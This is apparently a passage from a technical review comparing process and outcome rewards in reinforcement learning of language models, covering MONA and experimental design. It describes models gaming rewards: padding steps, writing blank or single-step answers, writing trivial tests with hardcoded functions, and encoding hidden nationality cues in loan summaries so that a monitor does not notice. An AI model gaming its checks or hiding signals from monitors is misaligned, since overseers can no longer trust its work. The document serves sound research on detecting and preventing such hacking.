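The paper reports no KL distances, but its sampling procedure allows a rough estimate. By the best-of-n formula given earlier, choosing the best of 96 solutions gives a KL distance of about 3.6 nats. Choosing the best of 96 candidates at each of four steps gives up to four times that distance, or about 14 nats. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time, keeping only its correct solutions gives a distance of log(1/0.6), or about 0.5 nats.

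These estimates are uncertain in both directions. The solutions labeled for the process reward model averaged about six steps, which would raise the upper bound to about 21 nats. But Uesato and colleagues noticed in related experiments that all 96 candidates for a step often made the same mistake. Choosing among identical candidates adds no KL, so the true figure could be far below the bound. The 60% is close to the fine-tuned model's accuracy when it always picks the most likely next token. Random samples are probably correct less often, and problems vary in difficulty, so filtering for correct answers probably adds somewhat more than 0.5 nats.

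Repeating the rounds widens the difference. Filtering for correctness has no further effect once a model writes only correct solutions. But choosing the best of 96 twice, with perfect imitation in between, is equivalent to choosing the best of 9,216, which gives a KL divergence of about 8.1 nats from the original model.

All of this describes the selected samples, not the model trained to imitate them. The model imitated them imperfectly because training stopped when validation loss began to rise. The fine-tuned model initially got 41.1% of answers wrong when it wrote a single solution by choosing the most likely token at each step. Final-answer training lowered this to 35.0%, process-reward training to 34.4% and outcome-reward-model training to 31.2%. The process rule could select far more strongly than the final-answer rule, but the two improved single-solution accuracy about equally.

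Selection strength could still explain part of the improvement for the prompted model. That model solved about 22% of problems in a single sample, so keeping only its correct solutions produces a KL divergence of about 1.5 nats, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 96 solutions with the outcome reward model. Choosing the best of 11 instead would have made the selection strengths roughly equal. If reasoning errors had still fallen to around 5.5%, stronger selection could not have been the reason.

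### Summed and averaged step scores

A few rounds of imitation put limited optimization pressure on a reward model. PPO and GRPO can apply much more, and training with them soon revealed flaws in process reward models.

The filler steps described earlier, which Gao, Xu and colleagues observed in 2024, are an early example. All their runs used a KL coefficient of 0.1, but this did not make the optimization pressure equal. In the exact solution, a reward of 5 for a correct answer multiplies a response's probability by exp(50), while the padded response's total score of 146 would multiply it by exp(1,464). In practice the penalty did not restrain optimization of either reward much, and it was almost thirty times weaker relative to the padded score than relative to the correct-answer reward.

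The published accuracy figures also understate the damage from summed step scores. The figures for summed step scores are from after one pass through the data, before performance got even worse, while those for correct-answer rewards are from after five passes.

Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and length normalization, by adding pointless or repeated steps to correct solutions. With either remedy, a padded solution could still score higher than the original.

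Models can also exploit an average of step scores. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) added the average step score to the outcome reward, a method they call blending. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on final answers and with their own method, PROF, which uses step scores only to choose training examples. The table shows each method's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, including two versions of PROF.

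| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward | Blended reward | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2%, 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6%, 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4%, 22.7% |

Blending was worse than the outcome reward alone for every model. With the 7B model, responses grew long and repetitive, and entropy fell almost to zero.

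PROF samples eight responses per problem and trains on four, balancing correct and incorrect ones as evenly as possible. It keeps the correct responses with the highest average step scores. One version picks the incorrect responses at random, and the other keeps those with the lowest scores. The reward still depends only on the final answer.

Filtering responses by a score also optimizes that score. As Ye and colleagues sampled more responses, up to 16, while still keeping four, accuracy rose and then fell. It began to fall later in the version that applied step scores only to correct responses. This resembles the overoptimization curve for best-of-n, with the process reward model as the proxy.

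### Flawed reasoning in correct answers

Ye and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check correct responses for flawed reasoning. It found flaws in 8% of those from the model trained with GRPO and 6% of those from the PROF model. The paper gives no margin of error for this difference, and there are reasons to doubt that better reasoning explains all of it.

The instructions for the check count skipped steps as a flaw. PROF penalizes solutions written as a single step, and its models write more steps, so some of the gain could come from explaining the same reasoning more fully. PROF also chooses from twice as many responses as the GRPO run and balances correct and incorrect ones. A control that kept this balance but filtered at random was only slightly more accurate than GRPO. Ye and colleagues did not report how often the control's reasoning was flawed.

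The filter is only moderately good at finding flaws. Before training, 26% of the 7B model's correct responses contained flawed reasoning. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed responses, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%. This lowers the share of flawed responses among those kept to about 18%.

With outcome rewards alone, the rate dropped much more, from 26% before training to 8% after it. These figures may not be directly comparable, since the 8% comes from test problems and the 26% from a separate set of 2,000 samples. Still, outcome training does not seem to have made flawed reasoning more common in this experiment.

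Ye and colleagues ran one comparison at matched compute, which included generating responses, training on them and scoring their steps. Both methods sampled 16 responses per problem, and PROF trained on eight of them. PROF's accuracy was almost 2 percentage points higher. They did not repeat the check for flawed reasoning under these conditions.

### Two process rewards that fail at different times

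Process reward models can differ greatly in how long they hold up during training. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, built one without human labels or known answers. They trained it to find the first wrong step in a solution, guided by the probabilities that a language model assigns to marking each step correct or incorrect. For comparison, they trained a supervised version on human step labels, using the same solutions and the same 14B base model.

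They then used both for reinforcement learning with the same settings: 532 iterations of 512 responses each, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and three random seeds. They valued steps using the minimum rule from Cheng and colleagues. The table shows when hacking began.

| Policy | Supervised step scores | Unsupervised step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Around iteration 30 | Around iteration 100 |
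| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before iteration 50 | Not within 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred iterations | Not within 532 iterations |

The policies also hacked the two reward models differently. With the supervised reward model, the policy wrote little more than blank lines, which scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised reward model, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped, which scored as high as 0.99.

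To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues used the supervised method to train a third reward model on labels from the unsupervised model. The policy stopped producing blank responses and began writing a whole solution as one long step. The type of hack therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on how the reward model learns from them.

The unsupervised reward might only delay hacking. For Qwen2.5-7B, it delayed onset by a factor of about three. The same factor would put onset before iteration 150 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that run finished without hacking. The delay may be longer for some policies, or hacking may not increase their reward at all. Longer runs would be needed to distinguish these possibilities.

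The accuracy results depend heavily on the choice of checkpoint. For runs that hacked, Gadetsky and colleagues evaluated the last checkpoint saved before hacking began, and they mark these results clearly. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averages 45.8% across three benchmarks with supervised step scores and 43.2% with outcome rewards alone. These averages favor the supervised step scores, but by the end of training those scores had produced a model that barely answered. The other two policies trained only on supervised step scores are missing from the results because they hacked too early to evaluate.

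This is the only study in this section that plots KL distance. When hacking began, KL rose sharply and response length dropped. Both before and after onset, Qwen2.5-7B stayed closer to the reference policy under the unsupervised reward than under the supervised one. But in one supervised run, KL fell again around iteration 300 while the model was still hacking. It had switched from blank responses to continuing the instructions in the prompt. Two checkpoints at the same KL distance can therefore behave very differently.

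Combining step scores with a correct-answer reward on a tenth of the data did not reliably prevent reward hacking. In one run of the 1.5B model, hacking began earlier with the combined reward than with supervised step scores alone.

### An agent that works too long

The same problem can arise for agents, which may take dozens of actions before anyone can judge the result. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9B model to edit film trailers. The four types of task are selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions.

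One run used only an outcome reward for the finished edit. Another added a process reward, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring each turn −1, 0 or 1. A different model and fixed checks judged the finished edits. The training algorithm normalized both rewards and gave the process reward half the weight of the outcome reward.

With this weight fixed, the process reward rose throughout the 50 updates, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent increasingly gathered evidence without delivering an edit. The table shows results on new films after training.

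| Training reward | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus process, decayed weight | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

Summing scores cannot explain the extra activity, because each turn's process score affected only that turn, as in MONA. The judge's rule against repetition applied only when the agent ran the same command three turns in a row, got the same output each time, and was clearly doing redundant work, so slightly varied checks would not have triggered it.

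For the decayed run, Zhao and colleagues started from update 20 of the fixed-weight run and reduced the process weight to zero by update 30. The two runs share their first 20 updates, so their later difference must come from the change in weight or from chance. Chance remains possible because each was a single run, but the gap in unfinished attempts is very large.

The process reward seems to have helped early in training and hurt later, so how it compares with the outcome reward alone depends on when training stops. The comparison also varies by task. On adding sound and transitions, by far the longest task for the untrained agent, even the fixed-weight run scored higher than the outcome-only run (0.239 against 0.201), and the decayed run scored 0.293. On the other three tasks, the fixed-weight run scored lower than the outcome-only run.

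The runs had equal numbers of updates but used different amounts of compute. Over the last ten updates, the fixed-weight agent averaged 80.5 turns per training attempt, compared with 43.8 for the outcome-only agent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the runs generated different amounts of text despite having equal updates, and describe their results as comparisons of complete recipes.

### An audit of the comparisons

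The table summarizes what each study held equal or reported for its policy training.

| Study | Updates | KL coefficient | KL distance | Compute | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Five rounds; best round kept for each model | No penalty described | Not reported | Not reported | Fine-tuning on human solutions went with fewer reasoning errors; no clear difference between rewards after it |
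| Gao, Xu and colleagues | Five passes; summed scores reported after one | Equal (0.1) | None in the main text | Not given by reward type | Summed step scores reward padding |
| Ye and colleagues | Equal responses trained on per problem; settings tuned for each method | Equal (0.001) | Not reported | Matched in one accuracy comparison | Blending lowers accuracy; a small gain in reasoning quality from PROF is uncertain |
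| Gadetsky and colleagues | 532 iterations planned; hacked runs evaluated earlier | Equal (0.001) | Plotted | Not reported | The labels behind a process reward affect when and how hacking begins |
| Zhao and colleagues | Equal (50) | None listed | Not reported | Unequal | A process reward can help early in training and harm later |

None of these studies compares misbehavior under process and outcome rewards at matched KL distance. A modest difference in optimization could therefore produce the small differences, such as 8% against 6% for flawed reasoning. The missing comparison matters less for the blank responses, because an answer checker never rewards them.

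## Short-horizon training with overseer approval: MONA and its reproduction

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) stops an early step from getting credit for the rewards of later steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments and gave both methods the same step-level rewards. Their experiments therefore measure the effect of crediting earlier steps for later rewards, not the effect of process rewards, which both models received.

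### How MONA assigns credit

In state *s*ᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action *a*ᵢ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

where *T* is the last step and the discount factor γ can give later rewards less weight. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's judgment:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

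A model trained this way can still carry out long plans if the overseer would endorse each step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA learns an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would expect. If the approval instead equals the future reward an expert would expect, MONA does at least as well as imitating the expert. Real overseers know less than this, so MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. Because MONA gives up such strategies, they did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

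MONA targets multi-step hacks, which no single step can achieve. In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues say that their coding agent sometimes used a single-step hack instead, writing a separate branch for each expected test case, although a penalty on long code made this a poor strategy. MONA's misbehavior rate therefore depends on whether single-step hacks count as misbehavior.

### Writing tests, then code

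In the coding environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The gold reward came from separate, high-quality tests. The model was prompted to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, because it was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have had little room to improve it.

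Farquhar and colleagues trained ten runs with MONA and ten with ordinary reinforcement learning, for about 1,500 updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a high training reward but did badly on the separate tests. MONA did much better on those tests despite earning less training reward.

In their reading of the transcripts, both agents made obvious mistakes early on, such as writing a function for the smaller of two numbers that returned the larger. Both wrote noticeably better code after about 300 to 400 updates, but by about update 500 the ordinary agent was hacking heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent later settled on returning a constant.

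An experimenter who stopped at update 400 would have found two agents of similar ability and no clear hacking, and would probably have concluded that letting rewards flow back to earlier steps is harmless, at least in this environment. The only warning was in the tests the agents wrote, which the experimenter would have missed by measuring only code quality. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of words, every test by the ordinary agent used a single word or an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested sentences and single letters.

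The full runs also can't show whether MONA prevented the hack or only delayed it. The hack's onset was at update 500, and MONA trained for about three times that long without strong hacking, so any delay was at least about threefold.

### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

The second environment tests whether a model can pass information to itself without a monitor noticing. The model summarizes an invented loan application, and then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues first labeled each application by whether income exceeded expenses, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. They made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Nationality therefore predicts the label perfectly, while finances predict it 70% of the time. A decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not, so the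 best average without using nationality is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

A second model penalizes summaries that mention or hint at nationality.

In five runs of about 30,000 updates each, ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit, while MONA came close to it. To check the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. Given an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote neutrally about a Welsh applicant but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income.

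The monitor scored both agents below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A misbehavior rate based on the monitor would have been almost zero for both methods, however long training lasted.

The ordinary agent's strategy also changed during training. Farquhar and colleagues gave its summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and asked that copy to decide. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was mainly exploiting how any Gemini model reacts to tone. Later the agent did much better than the copy because it had also learned to decode its own hints, which turned a single-step hack into a multi-step one by the paper's definitions.

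The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. The approval comes from the expected future reward of a policy that pushes in exactly one box, sometimes with added noise.

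Farquhar and colleagues first solved this environment by value iteration, which computes the exact optimal policy for a chosen horizon. With perfect approval, a horizon of one action gave the intended behavior, and longer horizons made hacking more common. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Without any approval, a short-horizon agent did not learn the task, so its low hack rate was not evidence of good behavior.

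Farquhar and colleagues then trained small neural networks with PPO. Ordinary training again led to hacking, though not in every run, while MONA did not. In the first version of the paper, they reported three ordinary runs, and in one of them the network never learned to hack. A researcher who ran each method once would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no difference. The current version averages ten runs per method.

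### Whether MONA merely optimizes less

MONA might look safe because it trains the model less hard. Farquhar and colleagues do not report KL distances or results at several penalty strengths, and some details of their language-model training are proprietary. They say they chose hyperparameters that made both methods work, without tuning them for a particular quantity. This makes it unlikely that they weakened one method on purpose, but the same settings can still train a model harder under one method than under the other.

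The reward weights in the coding environment partly support this suspicion. The reward for writing tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Under MONA, differences in test quality can therefore change the return for writing tests by at most 0.1. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, that return also includes the code reward, which can vary by 1 or more. The test-writing and code-writing steps both train the same model weights, so rescaling the gradients would not remove the imbalance. If MONA slowed the drift toward trivial tests tenfold without preventing it, strong hacking would appear around update 5,000, long after the runs ended.

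The choice of environments matters too. Farquhar and colleagues say they worked hard to make hacking appear and to make it easy to observe. They also built a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The ordinary agents tried such schemes but ended up bidding to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues suspect the learning setup was the cause, because it involved longer episodes and updates from several agents. If so, training was too weak for the ordinary agents to learn stable collusion.

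There is good evidence that the MONA agent was not simply undertrained. It did better than the ordinarily trained agent on the separate coding tests, where an undertrained agent should do worse. Its code also kept improving throughout training, so an ordinary agent stopped before update 500 would probably not have matched it. In the loan environment, MONA came close to the best score possible without using nationality. An untrained Gemini model that read the MONA agent's summaries earned only about half as much as the agent, so MONA had trained the decision step well.

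These results are better evidence about the last step than the first. The loan agent rarely mentioned nationality even before training, so changing its summaries could barely increase the monitor's reward. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed that reward, so that it favoured mentioning nationality, and the results barely changed. MONA therefore put very little pressure on the summaries, and arguably optimized them less. That difference is part of the treatment and not a confound, because MONA works by removing the pressure that later rewards put on early steps.

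The unlearning test addresses the first step more directly. Farquhar and colleagues started PPO training in Camera Dropbox from a policy that always hacked. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behavior in about as many steps as it needed to learn that behavior from scratch. Three runs gave similar results. Weak training or a strong penalty on drift from the starting policy would have left the hack in place. The test also rules out the explanation that MONA never discovered the hack. However, it used perfect approval in a toy environment, and the paper reports no equivalent test for language models. The closest evidence for language models is that the coding agents tried multi-step hacks under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

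The value iteration result is even harder to explain by weak training. The one-action agent with perfect approval did not hack, although value iteration has no learning rate, no KL penalty and no risk of stopping early.

The exact solution to the penalized objective shows how MONA differs from a stronger penalty. Consider a task with a first step *a*₁ and a second step *a*₂. Adding up the optimal policy's probabilities over all second steps gives

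$$\pi^{*}_{\text{ordinary}}(a_1) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 + V(a_1)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad V(a_1) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{a_2 \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_2/\lambda}\right]$$

where *V*(*a*₁) is the reward the second step can earn after *a*₁, less the penalty for its KL distance. MONA drops *V*:

$$\pi^{*}_{\text{MONA}}(a_1) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1}{\lambda}\right)$$

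Rough numbers for the coding task show the size of the effect. A trivial function of about 30 characters loses roughly 0.5 less to the length penalty than an honest one of 300 characters, so suppose trivial tests raise *V* by 0.5. These tests also have a slight advantage under MONA, because the rater ignores coverage and a simple test is less likely to contain a mistake. A valid test with a wrong expected answer scores 0.3 instead of 1. If one test in ten has this error, the average score falls by 0.07, or 0.007 after weighting. If the reference policy writes trivial tests in 1% of attempts, the optimal policies write them at the following rates.

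| λ | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 1.1% |

With a strong penalty, the two methods look almost the same. The gap widens as optimization gets stronger, the opposite of what we would expect if MONA's safety came from weak optimization. A penalty strong enough to keep the ordinary agent near 1% would also limit how much its code improves, whereas MONA can optimize the code fully. But two runs at a single setting can't show this pattern, and how much MONA helps in practice will depend on the setting.

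Farquhar and colleagues discuss KL penalties and early stopping as alternatives. They object that distance from the starting policy is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is, and that the right strength is hard to choose if nobody can detect the hack. Their objections are reasonable, but they report no run that tests whether a well-chosen penalty would have done as well as MONA.

The test rater ignored coverage, and its scores had little weight. A rater that marked down repetitive tests and had more weight might have prevented the hack under ordinary training too, so the comparison does not show that process rewards fail whenever later rewards are credited to earlier steps.

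### Approval computed from outcomes

MONA's safety depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater with a frozen model that read each summary and made a decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained still had a horizon of one step, so the reward from its own later decision was not credited to its summary.

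Hacking returned quickly. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to favor Welsh applicants, and changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. A short horizon alone therefore does not prevent the hack. The agent coordinated with a frozen model instead of with itself, but the approval still rewarded whatever led to the right label.

This result also counts against the idea that MONA trains too weakly to teach a hack, since one-step training taught this one. But the new approval changed both what training rewarded and how strongly it could optimize the summaries. The original monitor gave nearly every summary the same score, while the frozen model's decisions produced clear differences in reward.

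Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by safety. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help. In the next safest, they predict how useful the action would be if the agent continued. They could also ask a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the approval without flagging the problem. Simulating the outcome gives less protection, and carrying out the full task to compute the approval recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers who call all of these "process rewards" could report very different hack rates for the same horizon and number of updates.

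### A reproduction with very short runs

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) set out to test what happens when a learned model supplies the approval. Heath started from the PPO results that Google DeepMind had released with the original code, which came from runs of about a million steps (single moves in the grid). Heath summarized these results but did not repeat the full-length training, so they confirm the published contrast but do not independently replicate it.

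For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves. One predicts the probability that the agent will behave as intended, and the other predicts the probability that it will hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. Heath tried several versions, with training lasting 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps. The table compares the best version with the released results.

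| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval pushed a single box into the hole in only 11.9% of episodes, so it must have failed in nearly all the rest. Its average true return was −0.363, compared with −0.5 for an agent that uses up all 50 moves without getting a box into the hole. A comparison of hacking alone would miss this failure, because learned approval looks as safe as ideal approval on that measure.

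Hacking in this environment is harder than doing the intended task, because the agent has to block the camera and then push in two boxes instead of one. An agent that rarely pushes in one box is unlikely to complete the longer sequence, whatever its incentives. Even the 11.9% may overstate what the agent learned, because an agent moving at random would also sometimes push in a box, and the reported comparison doesn't include an untrained agent.

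It also lacks an ordinary agent trained for 1,536 steps, which is about 31 full-length episodes. The released runs were about 650 times longer. If ordinary training raised the hack rate from 0.1% to 91.5% in only 100,000 steps, along the idealized S-shaped curve described earlier, the rate after 1,536 steps would be 0.12%. An ordinary agent would then look almost as safe as the one with learned approval, because of its short training rather than its reward.

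Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and describes the result as consistent with under-optimization. The classifiers may have constrained the agent, or their signal may have been too weak to teach it anything. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hacking back, and Heath lists runs of about a million steps as future work. Most configurations also used only one random seed.

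Even a longer run would test a narrower claim than the original. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA can prevent hacks the overseer cannot detect, but Heath's second classifier is trained on examples to predict hacking, so its approval penalizes a hack that somebody has already identified.

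## Experimental designs that separate reward type from optimization strength

Adding an equally short ordinary run to Heath's experiment would have matched the two methods on training length, but not on how far each moved from its starting policy or how well it learned the task. Experimenters have to choose which of these to equalize, and that choice determines what the comparison tests.

### Five measures for matching two runs

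| Match on | What it holds fixed | Question it answers | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | The number of changes to the weights | Which model behaves better on the same training schedule? | One reward may teach much more per update |
| Compute | The total bill | Which reward is the better use of a budget? | A judge can use most of the budget without training the policy |
| KL distance | Drift from the reference policy | Does one reward lead to more hacking for the same amount of change? | Changes in wording use up KL without affecting hacking |
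| Proxy reward | Progress on the score that training optimizes | Which model hacks more after the same progress on its reward? | The two rewards have no common scale |
| Task performance | Usefulness | Which of two equally useful models is safer? | A model can have the same score before and after its peak |

Researchers can estimate the total effect of changing the reward by matching on updates or compute. Matching on the other three measures is meant to estimate the effect at equal optimization, though none captures it fully. Gao and colleagues' warning about comparing algorithms by KL distance applies here too.

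Task performance is often the most practical measure, since a safe model that can't do its job is of little use. But on a task like Countdown, every attempt is an honest success, a hack or a failure, so a rise in hacking can reduce honest successes. A separate test of ability helps, such as similar problems with the loophole closed. Experimenters should also record whether performance was still rising at each checkpoint.

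Saving regular checkpoints is better than stopping the runs at a matched point, because experimenters can then make all five comparisons from the same runs.

### Measuring KL distance

Nobody can compute the KL distance between two language models exactly, so experimenters estimate it from sampled responses. Let *v* be the probability of a sampled response under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained model. Two common estimators average one of these quantities over responses from the trained model:

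$$k_1 = -\log v, \qquad k_3 = v - 1 - \log v$$

In theory, both *k*₁ and *k*₃ average to the true KL divergence. *k*₃ is popular, including in GRPO, partly because it can't be negative for a single response, as *k*₁ can. But Liu and colleagues warn that *k*₃ can be badly biased or have infinite variance when the two policies differ greatly.

For example, suppose the reference policy refuses a request half the time and otherwise gives one fixed answer, while the trained model refuses once in 1,000 attempts. The true KL distance is 0.69 nats. About 90% of samples of 100 responses contain no refusals, and the *k*₃ estimate is then 0.19. If the sample contains one refusal, the estimate is 5.1. The *k*₁ estimates in the same two cases are 0.69 and 0.62. A strongly optimized model can therefore appear to have barely moved from the reference policy when KL is estimated with *k*₃.

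Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found a similar problem in a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. With one response to each of 512 prompts, *k*₁ averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while *k*₃ averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Their estimator also samples responses, but at each position it computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. With the same samples, its standard deviation was 0.11.

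Noise in the KL estimate also affects training. When Amini and colleagues used *k*₁ to calculate the gradient of the penalty, five repeated runs varied widely in both reward and KL distance. With their own estimator, the runs varied much less.

For a matched comparison, experimenters should measure KL distance separately from the training log. They can use a fixed set of held-out prompts and sample responses at temperature 1 so that the responses follow the model's actual probabilities. If training resets the reference policy, they should still measure KL distance from the original model.

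Response-level KL is the right measure for the caps on hack rates given earlier, while KL per token better shows how much the model's wording has changed. Experimenters should report both, along with the average length, because the response-level KL can't be recovered from an average of per-token values. Suppose one response has 100 tokens, another has 900, and each has a log-ratio of 5 nats. The response-level average is 5 nats. Averaging the two per-token figures gives 0.028, and multiplying that by the average length of 500 tokens gives almost 14 nats.

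Both arms also have to use the same version of the KL penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with four versions.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ | Stable; correct gradient on average | No penalty on average; sometimes unstable |
| *k*₃ | Training collapsed | Stable; biased gradient |

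At λ = 0.05, a Qwen2.5-7B model did better with *k*₁ in the reward than with *k*₃ in the loss. The average relative gains were 6% on mathematics questions and 19% on science questions. Readers could easily mistake a difference of this size between two arms for an effect of reward type.

### Proxy rewards on different scales

An average step score of 0.8 and a pass rate of 80% don't represent the same amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues could put their proxies on a common scale because every proxy predicted the same preference labels. They set each proxy's starting average to zero, then rescaled the proxy to fit a validation set of labels. A step judge and a test suite predict different things, so they can't be put on a common scale this way.

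Dividing each gain by the reward's standard deviation under the starting model doesn't solve the problem either. If the model starts by passing half its tests, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a perfect pass rate is a gain of only one standard deviation. If it starts at 1%, a perfect pass rate is a gain of about ten. An average step score that starts at 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05 can rise by at most eight standard deviations.

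A better approach is to score every checkpoint with both rewards. If the process-trained model scores as high on the outcome reward as the outcome-trained one but hacks less, weak optimization of the outcome is an unlikely explanation. If it scores much lower, weak optimization could still explain the difference in hacking.

### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors, in this case reward type and KL penalty. The task needs a known reward hack and a gold measure that training never uses. The LeetCode environment described earlier has both.

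- **Rewards.** The outcome reward is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. The process reward is a judge's average score for the steps, from 0 to 1, where each step's score depends only on the quality of that step.
- **Penalties.** Each reward has four KL coefficients: zero and three positive values, such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Short pilot runs should confirm that they lead to clearly different KL distances.
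- **Runs.** Each of the eight combinations has five seeds, for 40 runs of 400 updates.
- **Checkpoints.** Every 20 updates, the experimenters evaluate the model on the same 500 held-out problems and record hacks, gold performance, both proxy rewards, KL distance and response length.

Testing a KL coefficient of zero matters because developers increasingly omit the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. Setting the coefficient to zero also shows what each reward does when no penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

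All 40 runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same problems. Runs that share a seed should also use the same problem order, because order can matter a great deal. *SimHack* compared eight problem orderings in a similar environment, including four designed to delay hacking and selected by simulation. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average under those four than under the others. The detector should rely on code and test results, since a KL penalty can hide hacks from a monitor that reads reasoning.

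This design needs a moderate amount of compute. *SimHack* used about 9,000 GPU-hours for 75,000 updates of models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. At that rate, the 16,000 updates in this design would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, plus the compute for the step judge. With 256 responses per update, evaluation would add only about 10% to the number of responses generated.

### Reading the results

Plots of hack rate against KL distance and hack rate against gold performance show most of what matters. Each plot has one line per run, colored by reward. A log-odds scale for hack rate makes changes at low rates visible. All lines in a plot start at the same point because the runs share a starting model.

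| Hack rate against KL distance | Hack rate against gold performance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards follow the same curve | Same curve | Optimization strength; one reward's runs simply went further |
| Rises under outcome rewards; stays flat or falls under process rewards | Lower for process rewards | Reward type |
| Rises under both, but more slowly under process rewards | Lower for process rewards | Both |
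| Lower for process rewards | Same curve | Process rewards cause more drift for the same improvement, with no safety benefit at equal usefulness |
| The two rewards cover different ranges | Any pattern | No conclusion about equal KL distance |

The four coefficients provide a check on KL distance as a measure. If runs with the same reward but different λ follow one curve, KL distance is probably a good summary of how optimization affects hacking under that reward. If they follow different curves, how a run reaches a given distance matters too, and a comparison at equal KL distance is less reliable.

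A simple model puts numbers on these patterns. Let *h* be the hack rate, *d* the square root of the KL distance, and *P* equal to 1 for process rewards and 0 for outcome rewards:

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = a + (b + cP + u)\,d$$

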